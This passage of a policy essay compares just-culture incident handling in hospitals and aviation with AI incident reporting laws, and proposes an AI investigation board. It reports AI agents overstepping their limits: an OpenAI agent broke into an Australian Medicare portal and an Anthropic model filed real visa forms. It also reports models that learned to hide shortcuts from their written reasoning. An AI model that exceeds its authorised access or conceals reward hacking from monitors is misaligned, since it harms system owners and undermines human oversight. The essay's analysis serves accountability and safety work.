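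In *Restorative Just Culture*, Kaur, de Boer and colleagues evaluated the change immediately afterwards. They spent nine days at the trust, interviewed mostly senior managers, and compared accounts and staff records from before and after the change, but they had no comparison trust.

| Measure | Result | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disciplinary and suspension cases in two units | Fell from 66 to 37 | The trust had frozen most suspensions |
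| Reports of adverse events | Rose by 7% to 18% a year from 2014 to 2017 | The rise covers years before the change, and the researchers assumed that the number of incidents stayed the same |
| Requests for face-to-face counselling | Rose from 283 to 378 a year | The trust was advertising the service more |
| Staff turnover | Fell from early 2015 | The trust was also taking part in a national programme to retain staff |

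The fall in suspensions shows that managers followed the new policy, but not that the policy made anyone safer. Disciplinary cases might also have fallen without it, since they started from an unusually high level.

The evaluation's best-known result is an estimated saving of £2.5 million, or about 1% of the trust's costs. Kaur and colleagues found that salary costs had fallen by £4 million a year and legal and termination costs by about £1 million. They attributed half of the total to the new culture, and called this share conservative but gave no evidence for it. If the right share were a tenth, the saving would be £500,000.

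The evidence for salary savings is also weak. Adjusted for inflation and for the organizations the trust had taken over, salaries cost £157 million in each of the two years before the change, £143 million in 2016/17 and £154 million in 2017/18. Most of the fall came in 2016/17. The researchers could connect only about £160,000 of the fall to reduced sickness and paid suspensions. The legal and termination savings are more plausible, because a trust that dismisses fewer people should spend less on dismissals.

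Two of the five researchers worked for Mersey Care, and another was Dekker. They concluded that the trust had achieved the "emotional healing" of those affected, but they list no patients, relatives or front-line staff among their interviewees. The evaluation provides reasonable evidence that a large employer can reduce discipline without an obvious disaster, but almost none about the people whom restorative justice is supposed to put first. A later chapter by de Boer and Kaptein, one of whom had worked on the evaluation, describes the evidence of economic benefits as anecdotal.

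Patient Safety Learning's *Transformative learning programme to improve workplace wellbeing and cut business costs* credits Mersey Care with 85% fewer disciplinary investigations and 95% fewer suspensions, even though its workforce more than doubled. The announcement promotes courses run by the trust and a university.

An organization can also adopt the vocabulary of just culture and keep punishing people. Before the change, Mersey Care officially regarded suspension as a neutral precaution, but its staff experienced it as a punishment. Some of its documents still used judgmental language after the change, and NHS England (2021) found that some parts of the trust had embraced just culture more than others. The best way to answer this objection is to check what managers do. A trust could publish how many people it suspends, for how long and on what pay, and how many return to their jobs. It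 should also count people who resign during an investigation, since otherwise managers could reduce the number of dismissals by making staff want to leave.

### Other evaluations

In *Restorative just culture significantly improves stakeholder inclusion*, Turner, Sveticic and colleagues (2022) surveyed staff at mental health services on Australia's Gold Coast and audited 19 incident reviews conducted under a new restorative procedure. Staff thought the culture was fairer and reported better experiences after incidents. The reviews included a wide range of people, and their recommendations were stronger than before. Stronger recommendations are more directly related to safety than staff satisfaction is, but they improve safety only if they are carried out. The audit was small, and Dekker was again one of the researchers.

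The wider research has a similar gap. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* reviewed 44 studies and found none that followed up staff reporting. Forty measured distress or recovery, and only five measured other safety outcomes. Staff generally did better where the organization was supportive and did not punish them. Most of these studies surveyed people only once, so distress may instead have led staff to view their employer more negatively.

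In 2019 New Zealand's Ministry of Health tested the approach on a much larger scale, using a restorative process to hear from patients injured by surgical mesh, a synthetic net that surgeons implant to support weakened tissue. About 600 people told their stories, according to the NZ Herald, and many described chronic pain or difficulty walking. The ministry designed the process with a patients' group, Mesh Down Under, and restorative justice specialists from Victoria University of Wellington. People could join a circle, have a private meeting at home or in hospital, or submit their story in writing.

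Wailling and colleagues surveyed and interviewed participants in 2020. Most felt heard and respected during the process. But many did not know what had become of the 19 actions the organizations had agreed to, and wanted faster progress. The Covid-19 pandemic had delayed the work. Some steps followed the survey, including an apology from the state accident insurer and a first review of claims it had declined.

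The evaluators came from the university team that had helped design the process, so their criticism of the follow-up is more convincing than their praise. The project also shows that patients can help set the terms of such a process, which partly addresses the problem of unequal power, but it did not give them control over what the ministry did next.

### Disclosure and apology in hospitals

American hospitals have a longer record with a related approach, the communication-and-resolution programme. After harm occurs, the hospital tells the patient promptly, investigates, supports the patient and staff, and offers compensation if its care was at fault. *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* (Benjamin and Gallagher, 2026) traces these programmes to efforts to promote openness in the late 1990s. Hospitals had long feared that admitting mistakes would bring more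 lawsuits.

The best test of that fear comes from Massachusetts. Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs*, compared four hospitals that introduced a programme with similar hospitals that did not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and liability trends worsened at none. The hospitals did not adopt the programme at random, but the comparison group makes this study considerably stronger than Mersey Care's.

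Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*, found that only 5% of events in a communication-and-resolution programme led to claims or lawsuits. The hospitals did not owe compensation under the programme's criteria in 91% of events, and where they did, the median payment was $75,000. Most of the programme's work is therefore explaining bad outcomes that do not qualify for payment.

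Hospitals find it harder to be open when they are at fault. *Case Outcomes in a Communication-and-Resolution Program in New York Hospitals* reports that programmes there handled events well when care had met the proper standard, but offered compensation less consistently when it had not. This supports the worry about unequal power. A low number of lawsuits is good news for families only if they received fair offers and knew they could refuse them. In a presentation, the Betsy Lehman Center (2025) calls these programmes best practice but acknowledges that strong evidence of their effects on patients and families has been lacking.

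Laws that require openness cannot easily make it sincere. Since 2022 the Australian state of Victoria has required hospitals to tell patients about serious adverse events, apologise and explain how they will prevent a repeat. For *Patient and Family Perspectives on Statutory Duty of Candour*, Adams, Bowditch and colleagues (2026) surveyed 72 people and interviewed 13. Most liked the idea of the law, although some doubted that a compulsory apology could be genuine. Half of those who had experienced an adverse event said staff had not been open about it.

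Only 26% of the 31 people who answered the question were satisfied with their meeting with the hospital. This figure probably understates satisfaction with the meetings, because only 15 had said that a meeting took place. Nearly half of those who had experienced an adverse event reported minor harm or none, so the law may not have applied to them.

The US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, now requires hospitals to declare whether they have a communication-and-resolution programme. Benjamin and Gallagher warn that legal mandates can turn such programmes into box-ticking. A better check than asking the hospital would be to ask families a few months later whether they got an explanation and whether the hospital kept its promises.

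### When the same person does it again

Suppose the nurse had twice before switched off a pump's dose alarm because the noise annoyed him, and had promised each time to stop. A third conversation would be hard to justify to the next patient. Dekker's checklist includes the question of what an employer has fixed by firing someone, and getting the person back to work is one of its four goals. But firing this nurse would remove a real danger.

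The restorative questions can lead to taking the nurse off the ward, because future patients need protection and the hospital is obliged to provide it. Mersey Care kept suspension for people who posed a threat, and Dekker and Breakey allow for sanctions after a fair process. The nurse may see little difference between removal for safety and punishment, but removal for safety should last only as long as he is a danger, and he should be able to appeal and to earn his way back.

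A disclosure programme may help a hospital identify clinicians who are repeatedly involved in poor care. *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* argues that these programmes require hospitals to assess their care honestly instead of asking whether they could defend it in court. A hospital that keeps those assessments could notice when the same clinician appears in several of them, though staff might then become less candid.

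The approach is less useful when nobody can identify a victim. A doctor who never washes his hands will probably infect someone eventually, but neither he nor the patient will know it, so the hospital has no injured person to invite to a meeting. It could ask a patient who caught an infection from someone else to describe the experience. If the doctor still did not wash his hands, Wachter and Pronovost's case for penalties would apply again.

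## Applying the separation to AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or behaviour of an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Several governments now require companies to report some of these incidents, but the reports go to bodies that enforce the law or can pass them to a body that does. None of the laws described below sets up a no-blame investigator.

Existing safety investigators can examine an AI system that contributes to an accident in their field. The NTSB has investigated crashes of self-driving cars, for example, and HSSIB could look into software that misreads scans in English hospitals. But no safety investigator is responsible for explaining why a company's AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own using tools such as a web browser) broke into a government website, as one did in Australia in June 2026.

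### Who must report what

The main American law already in force is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It applies to companies that train the largest AI models. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this causes death or injury.
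2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The Act defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

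Only the fourth category covers any near misses, and it covers only a few. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories but gives companies much less time. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in critical infrastructure, to report incidents that cause death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for most uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, Article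 73 covers almost no systems yet. A separate article already requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

| Rule | Start | Who receives the report | Usual deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | January 2026 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE Act | January 2027 | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred |
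| AI Act, Article 73 | December 2027 for most uses, on the proposed timetable | The national authority that supervises products on the market | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

Both American states also require companies to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

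The federal government has announced a broader duty with less legal backing. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) nevertheless quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

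Congress has passed nothing comparable. A House bill introduced in June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the 11 bills, one of which included incident reporting and outside audits, had reached the House floor by mid-September.

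By early December there were three more ambitious proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A regulator with that power would be closer to the FAA than to the NTSB.

### Whether authorities can punish a company for what it reports

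SB 53 does not stop California's Attorney General from using a company's report against it. The Office of Emergency Services may send reports to the governor, the legislature, federal authorities and state agencies. New York's office must consider sending the reports it receives to that state's Attorney General. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests, so journalists cannot use such requests to obtain reports that prosecutors may receive. According to CalMatters (2025), even the copies California's legislators see may have trade secrets removed.

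This is almost the reverse of the arrangement the FAA made with NASA, which publishes what pilots report but keeps their names from the FAA. The state laws are mainly meant to let governments respond to danger and hold companies accountable for it, and a report that an enforcement agency could not use would serve the second purpose poorly.

The penalties may even make it cheaper to stay silent. Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, and the same for breaking its own published safety framework. If an incident would reveal such a breach, reporting it could cost the company $1 million, while staying silent could cost $2 million if the state finds out. If the Attorney General always sought and won the maximum, staying silent would cost less on average whenever the chance of discovery was below one half.

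These penalties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which probably care more about lawsuits, customers and reputation than about a $1 million fine. Some of those concerns give them a reason to report, because a failed cover-up looks much worse than an early admission. But a company that expects nobody else to find out has little to fear from the fine.

The federal task force may be moving towards limited immunity. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. Emergent is a software vendor, and its account needs confirmation from an official text. If the account is accurate, the request is weaker than a binding law, and it covers companies rather than their staff.

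### What protects the staff

SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against certain employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

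These are strong rules for whistleblowers, who usually report what others have done, but just culture is meant to protect people who report their own mistakes, such as a controller who cleared two aircraft onto one runway. SB 53 forbids punishment for the disclosure but does not mention leniency for the mistake. It also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who misconfigures a test and tells her manager may not be covered, both because of her job and because the danger was too small. Other whistleblower laws may help her if she reports a violation, but not if she reports an honest error that broke no law.

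None of the RAISE Act's ten sections is about protecting employees, so staff in New York would depend on the state's general employment law.

### Disclosures and subpoenas in autumn 2026

Companies have published many incidents that these laws probably did not require them to report. In September 2026, OpenAI published six cases of agents misbehaving, the first under a new voluntary framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October it had disclosed 19 in total. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company rated two of the latest four "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

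Its rival Anthropic also reported an incident of its own that month. During a test, one of its models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

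Meanwhile the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) broke the news of the subpoenas in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, and CBS News also covered them in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarizes what a person familiar with the case told Axios. The FTC sent the subpoenas on 14 October. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make executives testify. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026).

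The FTC has good reason to want these documents. If a company told customers that its agents were safe while its staff were recording break-ins, the internal records would be the best evidence of deception. But the company also needs its engineers' frank notes on what went wrong to prevent a repeat, and the engineers now know that a government lawyer may read them. In aviation, Annex 13 would protect such analysis if it belonged to the safety investigators, but not if it belonged to the airline. AI companies investigate themselves, so none of the files are protected.

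There is no evidence so far that the FTC's investigation has made anyone less candid. The agency had confirmed the investigation by 5 October. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications a few days later, and OpenAI published four more cases two days after the FTC sent its demands. These disclosures are slight evidence against a chilling effect, but the companies may have prepared them earlier, and the White House was also pressing them to disclose. We also can't tell from the number of cases whether engineers have started to write less down. A better check would compare what companies publish with the intrusions that outside organizations detect on their own servers, much as radar could be used to check controllers' reports of near misses.

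### An investigation board for AI

People who want an AI version of the NTSB usually mean a body that could obtain a company's evidence, explain an incident and publish recommendations without imposing penalties. The best argument for one is that incidents at different companies resemble one another. NASA's reporting scheme was created for the same reason, after one airline's warning had not reached the others. In 2026, agents being trained or tested at both OpenAI and Anthropic got into live government systems. OpenAI began reviewing its earlier activity after an incident in July involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic's model filed 19 of its 20 visa applications in August. If every developer had quickly received an analysis of the July incident, Anthropic might have checked its test set-ups in time.

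Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public information is not enough for investigators, because it leaves out material such as an agent's written reasoning and browsing history. They divide the causes of incidents into features of the system, such as its training data; the circumstances, such as hostile instructions hidden in a web page; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the tools it used. They recommend that developers keep this material and provide it on request.

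In 2022 the United States government set up a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in which officials and industry experts studied major breaches. In 2024 the board published a report that severely criticized Microsoft. But it could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some of its members worked for companies with an interest in the subjects it studied. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members during an investigation. An AI board would need legal powers, full-time investigators and protection from dismissal, which only a statute can reliably provide.

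The board would also need to be separate from the proposed regulator. Under the MONITOR bill, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If an approved model then caused an accident and the regulator investigated it, the regulator would be reviewing its own decision. The SAFE AI bill would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they would learn a lot about how the models work. They could advise the board, as aviation regulators' advisers do in the EU, but they should not decide the causes of an incident they might have prevented.

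Funding is a smaller problem. New York will charge large developers to cover the cost of its office, and an investigation board could be funded the same way, provided the companies could not withhold payment from investigators they disliked.

A board could start with a small staff and a few serious cases. The 19 published cases may seem too few to justify a new agency, but they are only the ones that one company chose to publish. A more serious worry is that companies might tell courts and regulators to wait for the board's report. The law creating the board should therefore state that its work does not delay any other inquiry, and that evidence stays available from its original source.

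### How AI differs from aviation

Investigators of a plane crash can take custody of the wreckage and recorders, but most of the evidence from an AI incident is on the developer's computers. The developer decides what to log and how long to keep it, and may be the only party able to interpret it. Article 73 addresses part of this problem. Before telling the authorities about an incident, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The American state laws have no such rule for incidents.

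In other respects digital evidence is easier to handle. Police and safety investigators can each have a complete copy of a log, so they don't have to compete for it as they do for an engine part. Testing a model also doesn't destroy it. Investigators can put a saved copy back in the same situation and watch what it does. But models do not behave identically every time, so this can take many attempts. If an agent breaks out of its test environment once in 1,000 runs, investigators need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen. They would need a lot of computing power and an exact copy of the model, which the company may have since replaced.

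Removing names protects people much less in an industry this small. Even in European aviation, colleagues at a small employer can often guess who was involved. SB 53 covers only the developers of the largest models. From 2027 California must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents, but anyone who follows the industry may recognize the company from the type of model. However, because there are so few companies, investigators could agree on terms with each of them before anything goes wrong.

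Trade secrets would cause more disputes than they do in aviation. An explanation of why an agent misbehaved may depend on details of how its developer trained it, which competitors would want to know. Investigators could see everything and publish only what other developers need to prevent a similar incident. The developer should be able to point out secrets in a draft but not veto the report, because almost any embarrassing detail can be described as a secret.

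Some AI incidents are crimes that people commit with a model's help. A rule like the one that moves priority from the NTSB to the FBI would work when a criminal tricks an agent into stealing data. But it may take weeks to find out whether anyone gave the agent such instructions. If nobody did, as seems to be the case with the visa forms, there is no human intention to investigate, and investigators need to find out why the safeguards failed. Safety investigators should therefore start without waiting for the police to decide whether a crime occurred.

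A report on failed safeguards can also help future attackers. An account of a stall is unlikely to help anyone crash an aircraft on purpose, but a precise description of how an AI agent broke into a server might help someone break into thousands of others. Investigators may have to leave out the technical steps or delay publication until the owners have fixed the flaw.

### A model's reasoning as evidence

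Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. For someone investigating an AI incident, this text is the closest thing to a cockpit recording. It can show that an agent mistook a live website for a practice one, or that it recognized the site was live and carried on. Investigators can read it without putting a witness at risk.

A model has no career or liberty to lose, so legal protection would not make its reasoning more candid. But penalties during training can have an effect much like the one just culture is supposed to prevent. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the open discussions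 would have made the problem appear to be shrinking.

Training can produce this without any fear in the model, because it strengthens whatever earns a better score. If text that mentions a shortcut is penalized, a model can avoid the penalty equally well by not mentioning the shortcut or by not taking it. This was one training run at one company, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models, but the direction matches an earlier experiment at OpenAI. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model penalized for writing about its intention to cheat on coding tasks learned to hide the intention and went on cheating. The paper advises developers against strong training pressure on written reasoning, and Google gave its own result as an example of why it does not penalize what a model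 writes in its reasoning.

Investigators need the training records as well as the model's written reasoning, to find out whether anything had penalized the model for what it wrote. They should also check the reasoning against logs of what the model did, as they would check a pilot's statement against the flight data. When a company corrects a fault after an incident, it should not penalize the written reasoning that revealed the fault, or the next investigation will have less evidence.

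### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files, and *Breached!* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that three other government systems may have been affected. The agent needed no password because it had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through a public interface. *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes what happened next, drawing on the Guardian, TechCrunch and OpenAI's own account.

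| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the intrusion while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 11 September | Staff read the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security |
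| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken 84 days to tell Australia. About two-thirds of that time passed before OpenAI knew. A 72-hour reporting deadline starting in mid-August would have informed Australia about three weeks sooner, but it would not have required the company to look for intrusions. The American laws would probably not have required a report, since nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI.

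An inquiry into OpenAI alone would miss the Australian government's failures. OpenAI and Services Australia both have something to hide, or at least to be embarrassed about. OpenAI lost control of its agent, while Services Australia ran a server that accepted commands from strangers and took eleven days after reading the email to ask for details. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays inside the Australian government. Under Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the country that built it may take part. On that model, an Australian board would lead and an American one would help it get evidence from OpenAI. No treaty requires this for AI, so Australian investigators would depend on the company's cooperation or on slow requests between governments.

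As soon as it found the intrusion, OpenAI would have to save the exact version of the model, its instructions, tools and written reasoning, and any monitoring alerts for investigators. Services Australia would have to save its server logs, which OpenAI did not create and could not edit. Investigators could examine any discrepancies between the two sets of logs, then rerun the model against a copy of the portal cut off from the internet.

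*How staff are protected.* Suppose an engineer had left the test environment connected to the open internet, and a colleague had noticed strange traffic in June and ignored it. Investigators might find both facts in the logs but not the reasons. Perhaps the engineer was following a template that everyone used, or the colleague had already dealt with 50 false alarms that day. Investigators would interview both of them in private. The law would bar prosecutors, regulators and their employer from using the interviews against them, subject to a balancing test in exceptional cases. It would also stop OpenAI from punishing either of them for an honest error that came to light only because they described it. Someone who had knowingly switched off monitoring to save time would lose that second protection. Services Australia's staff would have the same protections.

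The Australian government announced that it would look into whether the breach broke the law, according to a TechCrunch story that Bot Mutiny cites. With a separate safety investigation, police could still obtain the logs from OpenAI and interview people themselves, and Australia could still claim compensation. Only the safety investigators' interviews and analysis would be unavailable to them.

OpenAI says that it wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A company should always warn a system's owner immediately, even if it can't yet explain what happened. OpenAI could have sent a warning in mid-August, to a security team rather than an inbox that staff checked once a day. The board could publish the basic facts within about 30 days, as air accident investigators usually do, and the full report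 once the flaw was fixed everywhere. It should be careful when quoting the agent's reasoning. A Fortune headline in September highlighted an agent's removal of an "obligation to be subservient", and a phrase like that, without the rest of the log, can mislead readers as badly as the paraphrased cockpit exchange did after the Air India crash.

### Whether to protect companies as well

The arrangement above protects employees but leaves the company open to penalties. The two are treated differently partly because investigators can compel a company to hand over its logs, but no order can make an engineer volunteer what she was thinking. Protection is worth granting where the information depends on someone's willingness to speak. Companies also choose their safeguards over months, so they have time to consider the penalties, which is also the best argument for prosecuting airlines instead of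 pilots. Immunity for companies would also be easy to abuse, because a developer could release a badly tested agent, report whatever went wrong, and leave outsiders to suffer the harm.

However, legal protection for individual employees is less useful when their employer decides whether they have anything to report, and companies have strong reasons to manage what employees say. A developer facing an FTC case or a large lawsuit would probably consult lawyers before its staff talked to investigators, as some British aviation employers have done. It might also tell engineers to discuss failures by telephone instead of in writing.

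Nobody in Australia seems to have noticed the Medicare intrusion, and the government learned of it only because OpenAI went back through its old records. Punishing a company for whatever it finds also gives it a reason not to look. Pilots know when they have made a mistake, but a developer may run so many agents that it misses most of their mistakes unless it pays people to search for them.

A reasonable compromise is to reduce the company's penalties without removing them. In Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting, an offender who confesses pays the expected penalty for staying silent. If a regulator has a 10% chance of discovering an intrusion that carries a $10 million penalty, a developer that reports it promptly would pay $1 million. To qualify for the discount, the developer would have to preserve the evidence, warn the victims and keep searching. A developer that kept no usable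 logs would get no discount, since otherwise the least expensive policy would be to avoid finding out what happened.

Compensation could be separate from both the investigation and any prosecution. The SAFE AI bill would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. If that liability did not depend on carelessness, OpenAI would pay for the damage to the Medicare portal without the victims having to prove fault. The company would then have less reason to stop its engineers from explaining how the agent got out. It would still have a reason to hide incidents that nobody else had noticed, so a duty to search for and report them would remain necessary.
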